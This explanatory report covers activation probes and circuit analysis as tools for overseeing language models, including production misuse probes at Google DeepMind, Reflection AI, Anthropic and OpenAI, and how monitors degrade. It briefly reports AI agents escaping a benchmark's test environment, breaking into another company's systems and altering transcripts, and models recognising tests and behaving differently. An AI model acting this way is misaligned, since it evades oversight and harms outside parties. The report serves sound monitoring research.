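# Activation probes and circuit analysis as oversight tools for large language models: how they work and what could undermine them

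## What it means to oversee a model by reading its internals

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and extends it one piece at a time. The network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can record. Overseeing a model by reading its internals means using these numbers to produce a statement about the model, such as that a reply is probably a lie or that the model has identified its input as a test. A method that does this is a readout. Most current research concerns either probes, which are small classifiers that score activations for some property, or circuits, which are maps of the parts of a network that carry out a particular behaviour.

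Usually, one frontier model reviews another's actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. Activations are not yet the main thing overseers examine.

### One prompt, followed through a model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from the AI company Anthropic. The model correctly continued with "Austin".

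The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. If every word and the colon count as one token, this prompt has ten. The model then converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding. The embeddings are the starting contents of the residual stream, which runs from the network's input to its output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes this stream as the model's main information highway.

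Along the way sit the layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") part, which works on one position at a time. Both add their results to the stream. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the update in a slightly simplified form:

$$x_{i}^{\text{after}} = x_{i}^{\text{before}} + A_{i} + M_{i}$$

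Here x is the residual stream at token position i, before and after one layer, and A and M are the vectors that the layer's attention and MLP parts add at that position. Because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, a vector recorded halfway up the network is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers so far have added. As Li and Subramani (2026) point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, this also means that any component can influence any later one, not just the next.

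The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. Recording the stream after every layer would give about 131,000 numbers for one token and 1.3 million for the Dallas prompt, which is too many for anyone to interpret by looking at them.

Only the last position, the one holding "is", has access to the whole prompt, because attention lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at that last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and "Austin" gets the highest score. The model appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

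An overseer would like to know what happened between the prompt and the answer. Lindsey and colleagues looked for features, which are patterns in the activations that stand for recognisable concepts, and traced how they affected one another. Features for Dallas switched on features for Texas, and those, together with features for "capital", pushed the model towards "Austin". The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To check that the model actually used the Texas step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

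Few results of this kind are clearer, but even here the researchers found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two-step route. They say their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The example shows that a model can take an intermediate step without writing it down, and that researchers can sometimes find that step.

### Probes and circuits

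A probe takes a recorded vector of activations and returns a score. In a linear probe, the score is a weighted sum plus a constant, *w · a + b*, where *a* is the vector. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that labelled positive examples score high and negative ones score low. To build a "Texas" probe, a researcher would collect prompts about cities in Texas and elsewhere, record the activations for each, and fit *w* and *b*.

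*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) credits the idea of probing a model's activations to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio. Researchers often fit a separate probe at each layer because information missing from the early layers may be easy to read in later ones. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) uses this approach. The residual stream has become the standard place to probe. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running probes on live models, lists truthfulness and deceptive behaviour among the properties people have probed for.

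A circuit is a small subset of the model's components, and the connections between them, that is responsible for a behaviour. Li and Subramani describe the two usual checks. Removing the circuit should damage the behaviour (necessity), and the circuit alone should reproduce it (sufficiency). A circuit's faithfulness is how much of the behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is switched off.

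Probes and circuits support different claims. A good score from the Texas probe would show that the activations contain information about Texas, but not that the model used it to get to "Austin", since the shortcut could have produced that answer. A circuit is a claim about causes, so supporting it requires interventions like the California swap.

### Black-box and white-box evidence

Black-box evidence comes from a model's inputs, outputs and written reasoning, while white-box evidence comes from its internal computation. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, lists four things overseers can examine: internal activations, which are the only white-box source of the four, the chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before or between its answers), the system's actions in the outside world, and messages between AI systems.

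The Dallas case shows the appeal of reading a model's internals, since a monitor that read only the text would have missed Texas. More generally, when a model reaches a bad decision without writing about it, someone reading the transcripts has little evidence of that decision until the model acts.

White-box evidence has drawbacks too. A competent person can read a transcript and argue about what it means, but nobody can interpret a vector of 4,096 numbers until someone has built a readout and shown that its scores track the behaviour of interest. Trust in the readout then depends entirely on that demonstration, which used particular data and a particular version of the model. White-box work also requires access to the model's internals, so an outside auditor who can only send prompts to a company's server cannot record activations.

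### Three jobs for an overseer

*Loss of Oversight*, UK AISI's longer report from May by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews and divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. A readout has to meet rather different requirements for each of these.

An auditor has time, so slow, expensive methods are acceptable and a person can look into every odd result. But a model may behave well because it has recognized that it is being tested, and then the audit reveals little about how it will behave after release. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen et al., 2025) found that linear probes could extract this recognition from a model's activations. An auditor with such a probe could discount tests that the model had recognized, or use the probe's scores to build more realistic ones.

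UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the monitorability of an AI system as the degree to which overseers can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and "other available evidence", which could include activations. Monitors have to catch mistakes as well as unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies, and a detection should trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review. The potential harm grows with the agent's access and the stakes of its task. The primer cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. Taylor, summarising *Loss of Oversight* on LessWrong, writes that developers are starting to use linear probes, a simple white-box method, for some production purposes, while more advanced white-box techniques remain experimental.

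White-box forensics, which means investigating an incident by examining a model's internals, requires a saved copy of the model or a store of recorded activations, and someone must have decided to keep one before the investigation starts. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI got out of their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a blog post about the inquiry, that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, and that METR found the agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR's 91-page report never mentions activations. The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers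 could not either.

In May, UK AISI judged that existing techniques largely worked for the systems of the time, but warned of more than twenty ways they could degrade. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues were reporting in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that, in tests of unreleased frontier models, many of the properties behind monitorability were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) expects chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models grow more capable. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) gives the same worry as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards present-day safety work. Reading activations is the natural fallback, but Taylor calls white-box methods "not yet mature enough" to make up for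 losses elsewhere, and UK AISI lists human-interpretable internal representations among the properties of today's models that may not last. Activation readings would be of little use as a fallback if they became unreliable along with chains of thought, so it matters how long they stay accurate.

### Scoring a readout

Suppose an auditor has ten replies from a model and knows that four are deceptive and six honest. A probe scores them as follows.

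| Score | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive? | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

To use the probe as a monitor, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm. A threshold of 5 flags three of the four deceptive replies, a true-positive rate of 75%, and one of the six honest replies, a false-positive rate of about 17%. Raising the threshold to 7 removes the false alarm but catches only half of the deceptive replies. Lowering it to 2 catches all of them but also flags a third of the honest replies.

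AUROC, which research papers report most often, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Four deceptive and six honest replies make 24 pairs, and the deceptive reply scores higher in 21 of them (the exceptions are a deceptive 6 against an honest 7, and a deceptive 3 against an honest 7 and an honest 4). The AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

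A monitor can have a high AUROC and still raise too many false alarms to be usable. If 100 of a million replies were deceptive, a monitor whose threshold gave a true-positive rate of 75% and a false-positive rate of 1% would raise 75 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. AUROC can also stay the same when a monitor gets worse. If a change to the model lowered every score in the table by 3, the ranking would not change and the AUROC would still be 0.875, but a monitor with its threshold at 5 would catch one in four deceptive replies instead of three in four.

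### Four tests of durability

A readout is durable if it keeps tracking the behaviour it was built for when circumstances change. Four kinds of change matter in practice, and each suggests a test.

New inputs are the most common threat to a readout's accuracy. A researcher might build a deception probe on short factual lies and then need it to work on a long transcript of an agent writing software. This difference between the data used to build a readout and the data it is later applied to is called distribution shift. The test for it is to score the readout on a kind of material that was not used to build it, keeping the original threshold. A random slice of the original dataset is not enough, because it shares the dataset's quirks.

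Developers also update their models, often without updating the monitoring. To measure how stale a readout becomes, researchers can freeze it, update the model and see how much accuracy drops. They should also fit a new readout to the updated model. If the new one works, the information has only moved, and refitting the readout is routine maintenance. If it fails too, the problem is more serious. Taylor would like researchers to measure whether concepts inside a model change during reinforcement learning (training by reward) and whether white-box methods become harder to build afterwards.

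Training pressure arises when a developer uses the readout's score to train the model, for instance by penalising replies that a deception probe flags. The score will probably fall, but this may be because the model deceives less or because the probe no longer detects the same deception. To tell which, the developer needs a measure of the behaviour that was not used in training, such as a held-out readout. For this reason, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor et al.) advises developers to keep their most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training. It adds that a held-out source is a real check only if it is unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the one in use.

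Finally, future models may compute differently. Some designs would let a model reason entirely in internal vectors instead of text, store its memories as vectors, or keep changing its weights between sessions. The experts whom UK AISI interviewed disagree about whether the first of these, latent reasoning, will become dominant. A probe fitted to one network is meaningless on another whose vectors encode things differently. For the method to carry over, researchers would have to be able to collect examples from the new kind of model, fit a new probe or trace a new circuit, and get a reading as accurate as the old one.

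## How a probe is trained and run as a monitor

The probes that companies have described in most detail are designed to detect people misusing a model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is hard because these requests resemble ordinary defensive security work and, to a lesser extent, everyday coding. In November, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) described a similar probe for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. The probes in the Gemini study score only what the user sends, whereas Reflection's probe also scores what the model writes and does in response.

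### Labelled examples

For the Gemini probes, cybersecurity experts collected and labelled short attack requests and "hard negatives", which are harmless requests that look like attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Without hard negatives, a probe could do well in training just by detecting that a prompt is about security. The remaining training data was ordinary user prompts and synthetic multi-turn conversations, only some of which build up to an attack.

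The researchers deliberately kept some kinds of prompt out of training:

| Kind of prompt | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | yes | yes | yes |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Short hard negatives | yes | no | yes |
| Multi-turn attacks and hard negatives | yes | no | yes |
| Long attacks and ordinary long prompts | no | no | yes |
| Disguised attacks (two sets) | no | no | yes |

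They used the validation data to make choices such as the threshold, and the test data to measure the result. No prompt appears in more than one split. Even the ordinary prompts differ between splits. Those for training came from one Google product and those for validation and testing from another, and the test set has only coding prompts while the validation set has none. A probe that does well on this test has generalized across several distribution shifts at once.

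Expert labels are expensive and Reflection AI used more than a million labels, so it had a language model act as judge. The judge split each recorded conversation into chunks, each holding one request, action or explanation, and worked through a fixed graph of policy questions for each chunk. If the possible answers led to different verdicts, the chunk stayed unlabelled. This probably makes the probe look more accurate than it is, because the same procedure produced the test labels and the test leaves out the ambiguous chunks. Some labelling errors have the opposite effect. When the researchers looked at chunks in harmful conversations that the probe had flagged and the judge had passed, many seemed to contain something harmful.

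How much text a label covers affects what the probe learns. Alfano and colleagues trained matched pairs of probes, one with a label for each chunk of a conversation and the other with a single label for the whole conversation. They scored the probes with a version of AUROC that counts only false-positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 still means chance performance and 1 is perfect. In one pair, the chunk-trained probe scored 0.900 at locating harmful requests, while the conversation-trained probe scored 0.641. The conversation-trained probe was slightly better at judging whether a conversation contained any harm, scoring 0.958 against 0.947. A developer needs chunk labels to interrupt a model at the right moment, but conversation labels are enough to list conversations for review.

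Positive examples are sometimes very scarce, especially when the probe is meant to detect misbehaviour by the model itself. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) found on spam and honesty tasks that, with only a few positives, adding many negatives worked better on average than keeping the two classes balanced.

### Choosing a layer

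The next step is to run every example through the language model and record its activations. Kramár and colleagues record activations from one layer in the middle of the network. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses probes that draw on every layer.

Researchers mostly choose a layer by trying several. Alfano and colleagues tested 648 configurations on Beam, combining three layers with six probe designs and various training settings. Layer 26 worked best for three of the designs and layer 30 for the other three, so the best layer depends partly on the probe. Their final probe reads layer 26, where each token has a vector of 5,120 numbers.

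Changing what the model is processing when its activations are recorded can also help. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* found that adding a prompt about the property of interest made probes considerably more accurate, especially when training data was limited or the test data came from a different distribution. The model then has to process the extra tokens, which removes some of the probe's computational advantage.

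### Fitting the weights

Training converts each score *s* into a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and measures the error with the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\,y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

*y* is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, so only one of the two terms counts for each example. A harmful prompt that scores 2 has *p* = 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. If the same prompt scored −2, *p* would be 0.12 and the loss 2.13. An optimiser repeatedly adjusts the probe's weights to reduce the average loss, while the language model's weights stay fixed. A linear probe on one layer of Beam would have 5,121 numbers to fit. Reflection's more elaborate probe has about 350,000, which is still far fewer than the model has.

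Training is harder when one label covers a long stretch of text, because most tokens in a harmful stretch may be harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* introduced a loss that gives more weight to the tokens currently scoring highest, and Alfano and colleagues adapted it. This loss mostly raises the scores of a few tokens that indicate harm in a harmful stretch, and in a harmless stretch it lowers the score of whichever token is closest to causing a false alarm.

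### From token scores to one score

The probe produces a score for every token, but monitoring requires one score for the whole prompt. Combining the token scores is called pooling, and the choice of method can greatly change the result. If 10 harmful tokens in a 10,000-token prompt score 5 and the other 9,990 tokens score −1, the maximum is 5, but the average is (50 − 9,990)/10,000 = −0.994, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

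The simplest design, the mean-pooled linear probe, takes the average:

$$f_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot a_j$$

where *a_j* is the activation vector of token *j* and *n* is the number of tokens. (The formulas here omit the constant *b*, which the probe adds at the end.)

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, proposed a moving-average probe to cope better with long texts. It keeps a running average that favours recent tokens and reports the highest value that the average reaches:

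$$e_j=\alpha\,(w\cdot a_j)+(1-\alpha)\,e_{j-1},\qquad e_0=0,\qquad f_{\text{EMA}}=\max_j e_j$$

With α = 0.5, the usual setting, ten adjacent harmful tokens in the example would raise the running average from −1 to 4.99. If they were scattered far apart, the average would peak at 2.

An attention probe learns which tokens should count. It first passes each activation vector through a small neural network to get a new vector *y_j*. It then has one or more "heads", each with a learned vector *q* that sets how heavily a token weighs and a learned vector *v* that scores it:

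$$f_{\text{attn}}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\sum_{j}\exp(q_h\cdot y_j)\,(v_h\cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j}\exp(q_h\cdot y_j)}$$

This is still a weighted average, so enough harmless tokens can outweigh the harmful ones. If a single head gives each harmful token 55 times the weight of a harmless one, ten harmful tokens in a 100-token prompt would carry 86% of the weight, and the pooled score would be about 4.2. In the 10,000-token prompt, they would carry 5% of the weight, and the score would be about −0.7.

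The MultiMax probe, which Kramár and colleagues introduced, drops the average and takes each head's highest-scoring token:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{j}\,(v_h\cdot y_j)$$

Harmless text can no longer dilute the signal, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would cause a false alarm about 1% of the time, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens would nearly always cause one.

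The design that Google DeepMind selected for its further experiments is a compromise between averaging and taking the maximum. It computes an attention-weighted average within each sliding window of ten tokens and uses the highest one. A stray token has less effect because it is averaged with its neighbours, and a cluster of harmful tokens stands out however long the prompt is.

Reflection's probe replaces the pooling formula with a small recurrent network. The network keeps 128 numbers and updates them at each token, so each score can reflect earlier messages as well as the current token.

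### Setting the threshold

Kramár and colleagues set the threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors on the validation data. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a hard negative. These weights reflect a business that handles enormous numbers of harmless prompts and can tolerate occasionally flagging a security researcher. A hospital or a weapons laboratory might well choose different weights, and a different probe could then perform best.

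To limit false alarms, Alfano and colleagues set thresholds so that the monitor would flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. They used separate thresholds for users' requests and the model's responses because harmless requests and harmless responses had different ranges of scores. They then tested the probe on other data without changing the thresholds. It flagged 5.4% of harmless conversations in the main test set and 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. On harmless conversations supplied by Gray Swan, a security company, the rate was about 19%, although the sample was small and the uncertainty large.

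A false-positive rate therefore depends on both the threshold and the inputs used to measure it, so it is hard to interpret unless the developer also describes those inputs. The threshold also depends on the model, because updating the model can shift the probe's scores.

### How the Gemini probes coped with long prompts

Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens. To test the probes at that scale, Kramár and colleagues padded short requests with the contents of software repositories. The ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attack versions, the harmful request came at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository.

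The table below gives the results for the main designs. The last column is the weighted error on the test data, calculated with the same weights used to set the threshold.

| Classifier | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Short attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean-pooled | 0.5% | 99.1% | 13.7% | 6.18% |
| Linear, moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 11.4% | 8.63% |
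| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 10.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 15.3% | 5.35% |
| Windowed attention (selected) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 8.6% | 2.64% |
| Best AlphaEvolve design | 1.7% | 4.8% | 9.7% | 2.53% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 9.4% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.6% | 2.04% |

The mean-pooled probe caught most short attacks and almost no long ones, as expected from averaging. The ordinary attention probe failed in nearly the same way. The paper's text attributes this probe's trouble on long prompts to too many false alarms, but the reported rates show no false alarms and many misses. The moving-average and MultiMax probes had the opposite problem. The moving-average probe also flagged three-quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security, which would make it unusable for anyone who does security work.

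An attention probe trained on long prompts missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, which shows that the activations contained the information needed to detect them. But this training cost 22 times as much, because the recorded activations did not fit in the accelerators' memory. The windowed probe was nearly as accurate after training only on short prompts, so in this case better pooling made up for most of the missing long-prompt training data.

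The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best, to design probes. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and closed roughly half of the gap between a plain attention probe and the best achievable performance. Both designs that the researchers kept use something similar to MultiMax. The best AlphaEvolve design tied with the windowed probe in repeated comparisons.

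A probe's error also depends on the random starting point of its training. Kramár and colleagues trained every design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. For the typical design, this lowered the test error by 0.3 percentage points. Replacing the mean-pooled linear probe with the best design lowered it by almost four points, so design matters more than the starting point, although someone who trains a probe only once may get a noticeably worse one.

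The selected probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as the larger language-model classifiers, because the model has already computed the activations and the probe adds only a small calculation. The probes outperformed the smallest language model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but Flash and Pro had slightly lower error than any probe trained only on short prompts. The uncertainty is wide enough that "comparable" is fairer than the paper's claim, made in places, that its probes outperform language models. Adaptive attacks, in which someone keeps reworking a request to get past the defences, remained a problem for every method.

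Other studies found that probes perform about as well as small language models. Cunningham and colleagues found that linear probes did about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% the size of the model the probes were protecting. *Detecting High Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) used probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, to detect high-stakes conversations. On unfamiliar data, the probes performed about as well as language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

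In Alfano and colleagues' study, a probe with the 5% budget detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, against 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model prompted to act as a monitor. Most of the probe's advantage was in locating the harmful chunks within a conversation. When the task was only to detect whether a conversation contained any, the figures were 94.1% and 92.6%. The probe also flagged more of the harmless chunks, 10.8% against 7.2%. On single requests outside a longer conversation, all three language models in the study did better than the probe at low false-positive rates. The probe learned from a million labelled chunks, while each language model had a written policy and one attempt per chunk. Neither the Gemini study's main comparison nor Reflection's includes a low-compute classifier trained on the text alone, so it is unclear how much of the probes' success comes from reading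 activations.

### Acting on an alarm

Once a score crosses the threshold, a system can block the reply, steer the model towards a safer one, or pass the conversation to a more careful reviewer. Blocking is unattractive because real misuse is rare. If 100 in a million conversations were harmful, a probe that caught 95% of them at a false-positive rate of 1% would raise 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Catching all 100 would add only five true alarms. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for true and false alarms to be equally common.

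A cascade addresses this by using the probe to select conversations for a check that takes more compute. If a language model reviewed the 10,094 flagged conversations, and also caught 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. Nearly half of the alarms would be real, and the language model would have read only about 1% of the traffic.

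That calculation assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. If the language model also wrongly flags the harmless conversations that the probe flags, the second stage removes far fewer of them. The limited evidence on this is encouraging. *Activation Monitoring*, an earlier paper comparing simple probes with text classifiers, found that their errors were uncorrelated. The second stage also cannot recover anything that the probe fails to flag, so the probe needs a low threshold.

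The first stage of *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses this freedom by escalating suspicious exchanges instead of refusing them. It can therefore flag a larger share of traffic without annoying many users, and a weaker classifier that needs less computation is good enough. Together with updated models and other optimisations, this design cut computation by a factor of 5.4. Combining linear probes with a separate classifier then improved performance. The final system used more than 40 times less computation than the original.

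Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, and call on the language model only for scores in between:

$$\text{decision}=\begin{cases}\text{allow} & \text{if } s\le \tau_1\\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1<s<\tau_2\\ \text{flag} & \text{if } s\ge \tau_2\end{cases}$$

The gap between the thresholds determines how many prompts go to the language model, from none when the thresholds coincide to all when they are far enough apart, and therefore controls the cost. Intermediate gaps gave the best results. Deferring about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything. Past a certain point, sending more prompts to the language model made the results worse, presumably because its wrong answers replaced correct ones from the probe. The error bars for most of these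 settings overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

When the monitor follows a conversation as it unfolds, the timing of its alarms also matters. Reflection's test set contained 2,828 conversations with a harmful chunk. At the 5% setting, the probe's first alarm came before the first harmful chunk in 279 of them, during it in 1,586, and after it in 795. The probe raised no alarm in the other 168. A late alarm is still useful to an investigator, but it may come after an agent has run a destructive command.

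A probe can raise an alarm in time only if the system waits for its score before releasing each token. Alfano and colleagues measured a 4.8% fall in output when the probe shared the graphics processors that run Beam and 64 people used the model at once. The typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to an additional processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%.

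### Probes in deployment

By January 2026, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had deployed cascades that begin with a probe, according to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*. Kramár and colleagues at Google write that their findings informed the misuse probes now running in public versions of Gemini.

Anthropic used probes again in April for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities with little human help. The probes monitored three categories of use, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the cybersecurity part of the model's system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model). Anthropic also gave only vetted partners access to the model.

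OpenAI added activation classifiers for cyber abuse to its safeguards with GPT-5.6, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) recounts. The companies have not settled on one design. Alfano and colleagues compare the published ones:

| Developer | Processing of each token | Combination across tokens | Text covered by one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | linear | rolling or moving average | one turn |
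| Google DeepMind | small neural network | attention in windows, then the maximum | whole conversation |
| OpenAI | small neural network | attention that fades with distance | one turn |
| Reflection AI | small neural network | recurrent network | one chunk |

All of these probes monitor for harmful use. OpenAI also uses probes to detect misconduct by its own models when they work inside the company. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (late October 2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of this monitoring. The layers above are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. A developer may have only a handful of genuine examples of such misconduct to train a probe on.

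## Whether a probe reads the model's state or the wording of the input

A model computes its activations from its input, so a probe can score well by picking up wording that tends to accompany the property it is meant to detect. The main comparisons for the Gemini and Reflection probes do not rule this out. A probe that detects wording can still be useful, but a text classifier could do the same job without access to the model's internals, and both would probably fail if the wording changed.

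Suppose a probe gives "How can I kill a person?" a high score for harmfulness and "How can I kill a Python process?" a low one, and does equally well on hundreds of similar prompts. This result shows at least that harmfulness is decodable, meaning that a simple formula can recover it from the activations. A developer would need further evidence to claim that the model represents harmfulness itself, so that its activations track harm whatever the topic or phrasing. The claim that the model uses this representation, so that altering it would change what the model does, would also need its own evidence.

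| Claim | Main tests | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The property is decodable | Score new examples; retrain the probe on random labels | Chance performance on new examples, or similar success with random labels |
| The model represents the property | Compare the probe with text-only classifiers and untrained networks; change the wording | The comparison does as well, or the scores follow the wording |
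| The model uses the property | Alter the activations and observe the output | The output does not change as predicted |

### Text-only classifiers

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones in seven open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, accuracy was nearly always above 98%. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored between 84% and 100% on the same task, and usually above 95%. Even probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, reached 94% to 98% on the three models tested this way.

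The probes did much worse on unfamiliar datasets. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B detected fewer than 1% of the harmful prompts in two new collections. It correctly classified 95% of the harmless prompts in another new dataset, so it was labelling almost everything harmless. These figures depend on a fixed threshold, and Wang and colleagues do not report whether the harmful prompts still ranked above the harmless ones. A new threshold might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

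To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama-3.1-8B still flagged about four in five of the harmless rewrites of one dataset. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probe correctly classified 96% of them as harmless. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes relied on the way people phrase instructions, and also on trigger words, since they flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary. The improvement after rephrasing is weaker evidence than the false alarms on the first set of rewrites, because a probe that classifies most unfamiliar text as harmless would also get the rephrased prompts right.

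When the researchers asked directly whether prompts were harmful, three of the models classified at least 96% of them correctly. But answering the question requires extra computation, so a correct answer does not prove that information about harm was already in the activations the probes used.

Harmful and harmless prompts in most datasets use different vocabulary, so a probe can easily learn to detect the vocabulary instead of the harm. To avoid this, Tsatsos (*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, 2026) trained probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that deliberately share alarming words. The Python example comes from this set. Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt absent from its training data, and then on prompts from the OR-Bench benchmark. The best text-only classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters,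 was trained on the same prompts as the probes.

| Classifier | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Benign but harmful-sounding OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.728 | 0.640 | not reported |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |

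On XSTest, the probes beat the text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20, and they beat it in every held-out group of prompts, which is good evidence that they were using more than vocabulary. On OR-Bench, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and for Llama the uncertainty intervals overlapped. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but roughly a third of the benign requests that sounded dangerous, so they were partly detecting the appearance of harm. Some of those false alarms may reflect debatable labels, which came from the benchmark's own moderation process.

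A threshold set to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

The two studies are compatible because Wang and colleagues' training data let a probe succeed by learning vocabulary and phrasing, while XSTest required it to learn something else. The hard negatives in the Gemini training data serve the same purpose as XSTest. A character counter is also a weak baseline, and a small language model trained on the same labels might have come closer to the probe's performance. In principle, a sufficiently capable text classifier could work out anything about a prompt that a probe could find in the activations, so the comparison measures how much of that work the model has already done.

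### Random labels

A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred training examples perfectly, whatever their labels. Testing it on new examples exposes most overfitting, but a probe may still succeed by memorising words that appear in both the training and test sets. Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, measure how easily this can happen. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label, keeps that label the same in training and testing, and trains a probe to predict it. Because the labels are arbitrary, the probe can score well only by memorising them. If a probe reached 95% on the real labels and 90% on the arbitrary ones, its score on the real labels would be weak evidence about what the model represents.

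A simpler check is to shuffle the labels across examples. Laubrock (2026, *Represented but misread*) did this with probes that tell German texts written by people from texts written by AI. Their average AUROC on held-out texts fell to chance (0.50), so their original performance did not come from memorising texts or from leaks between the training and test data.

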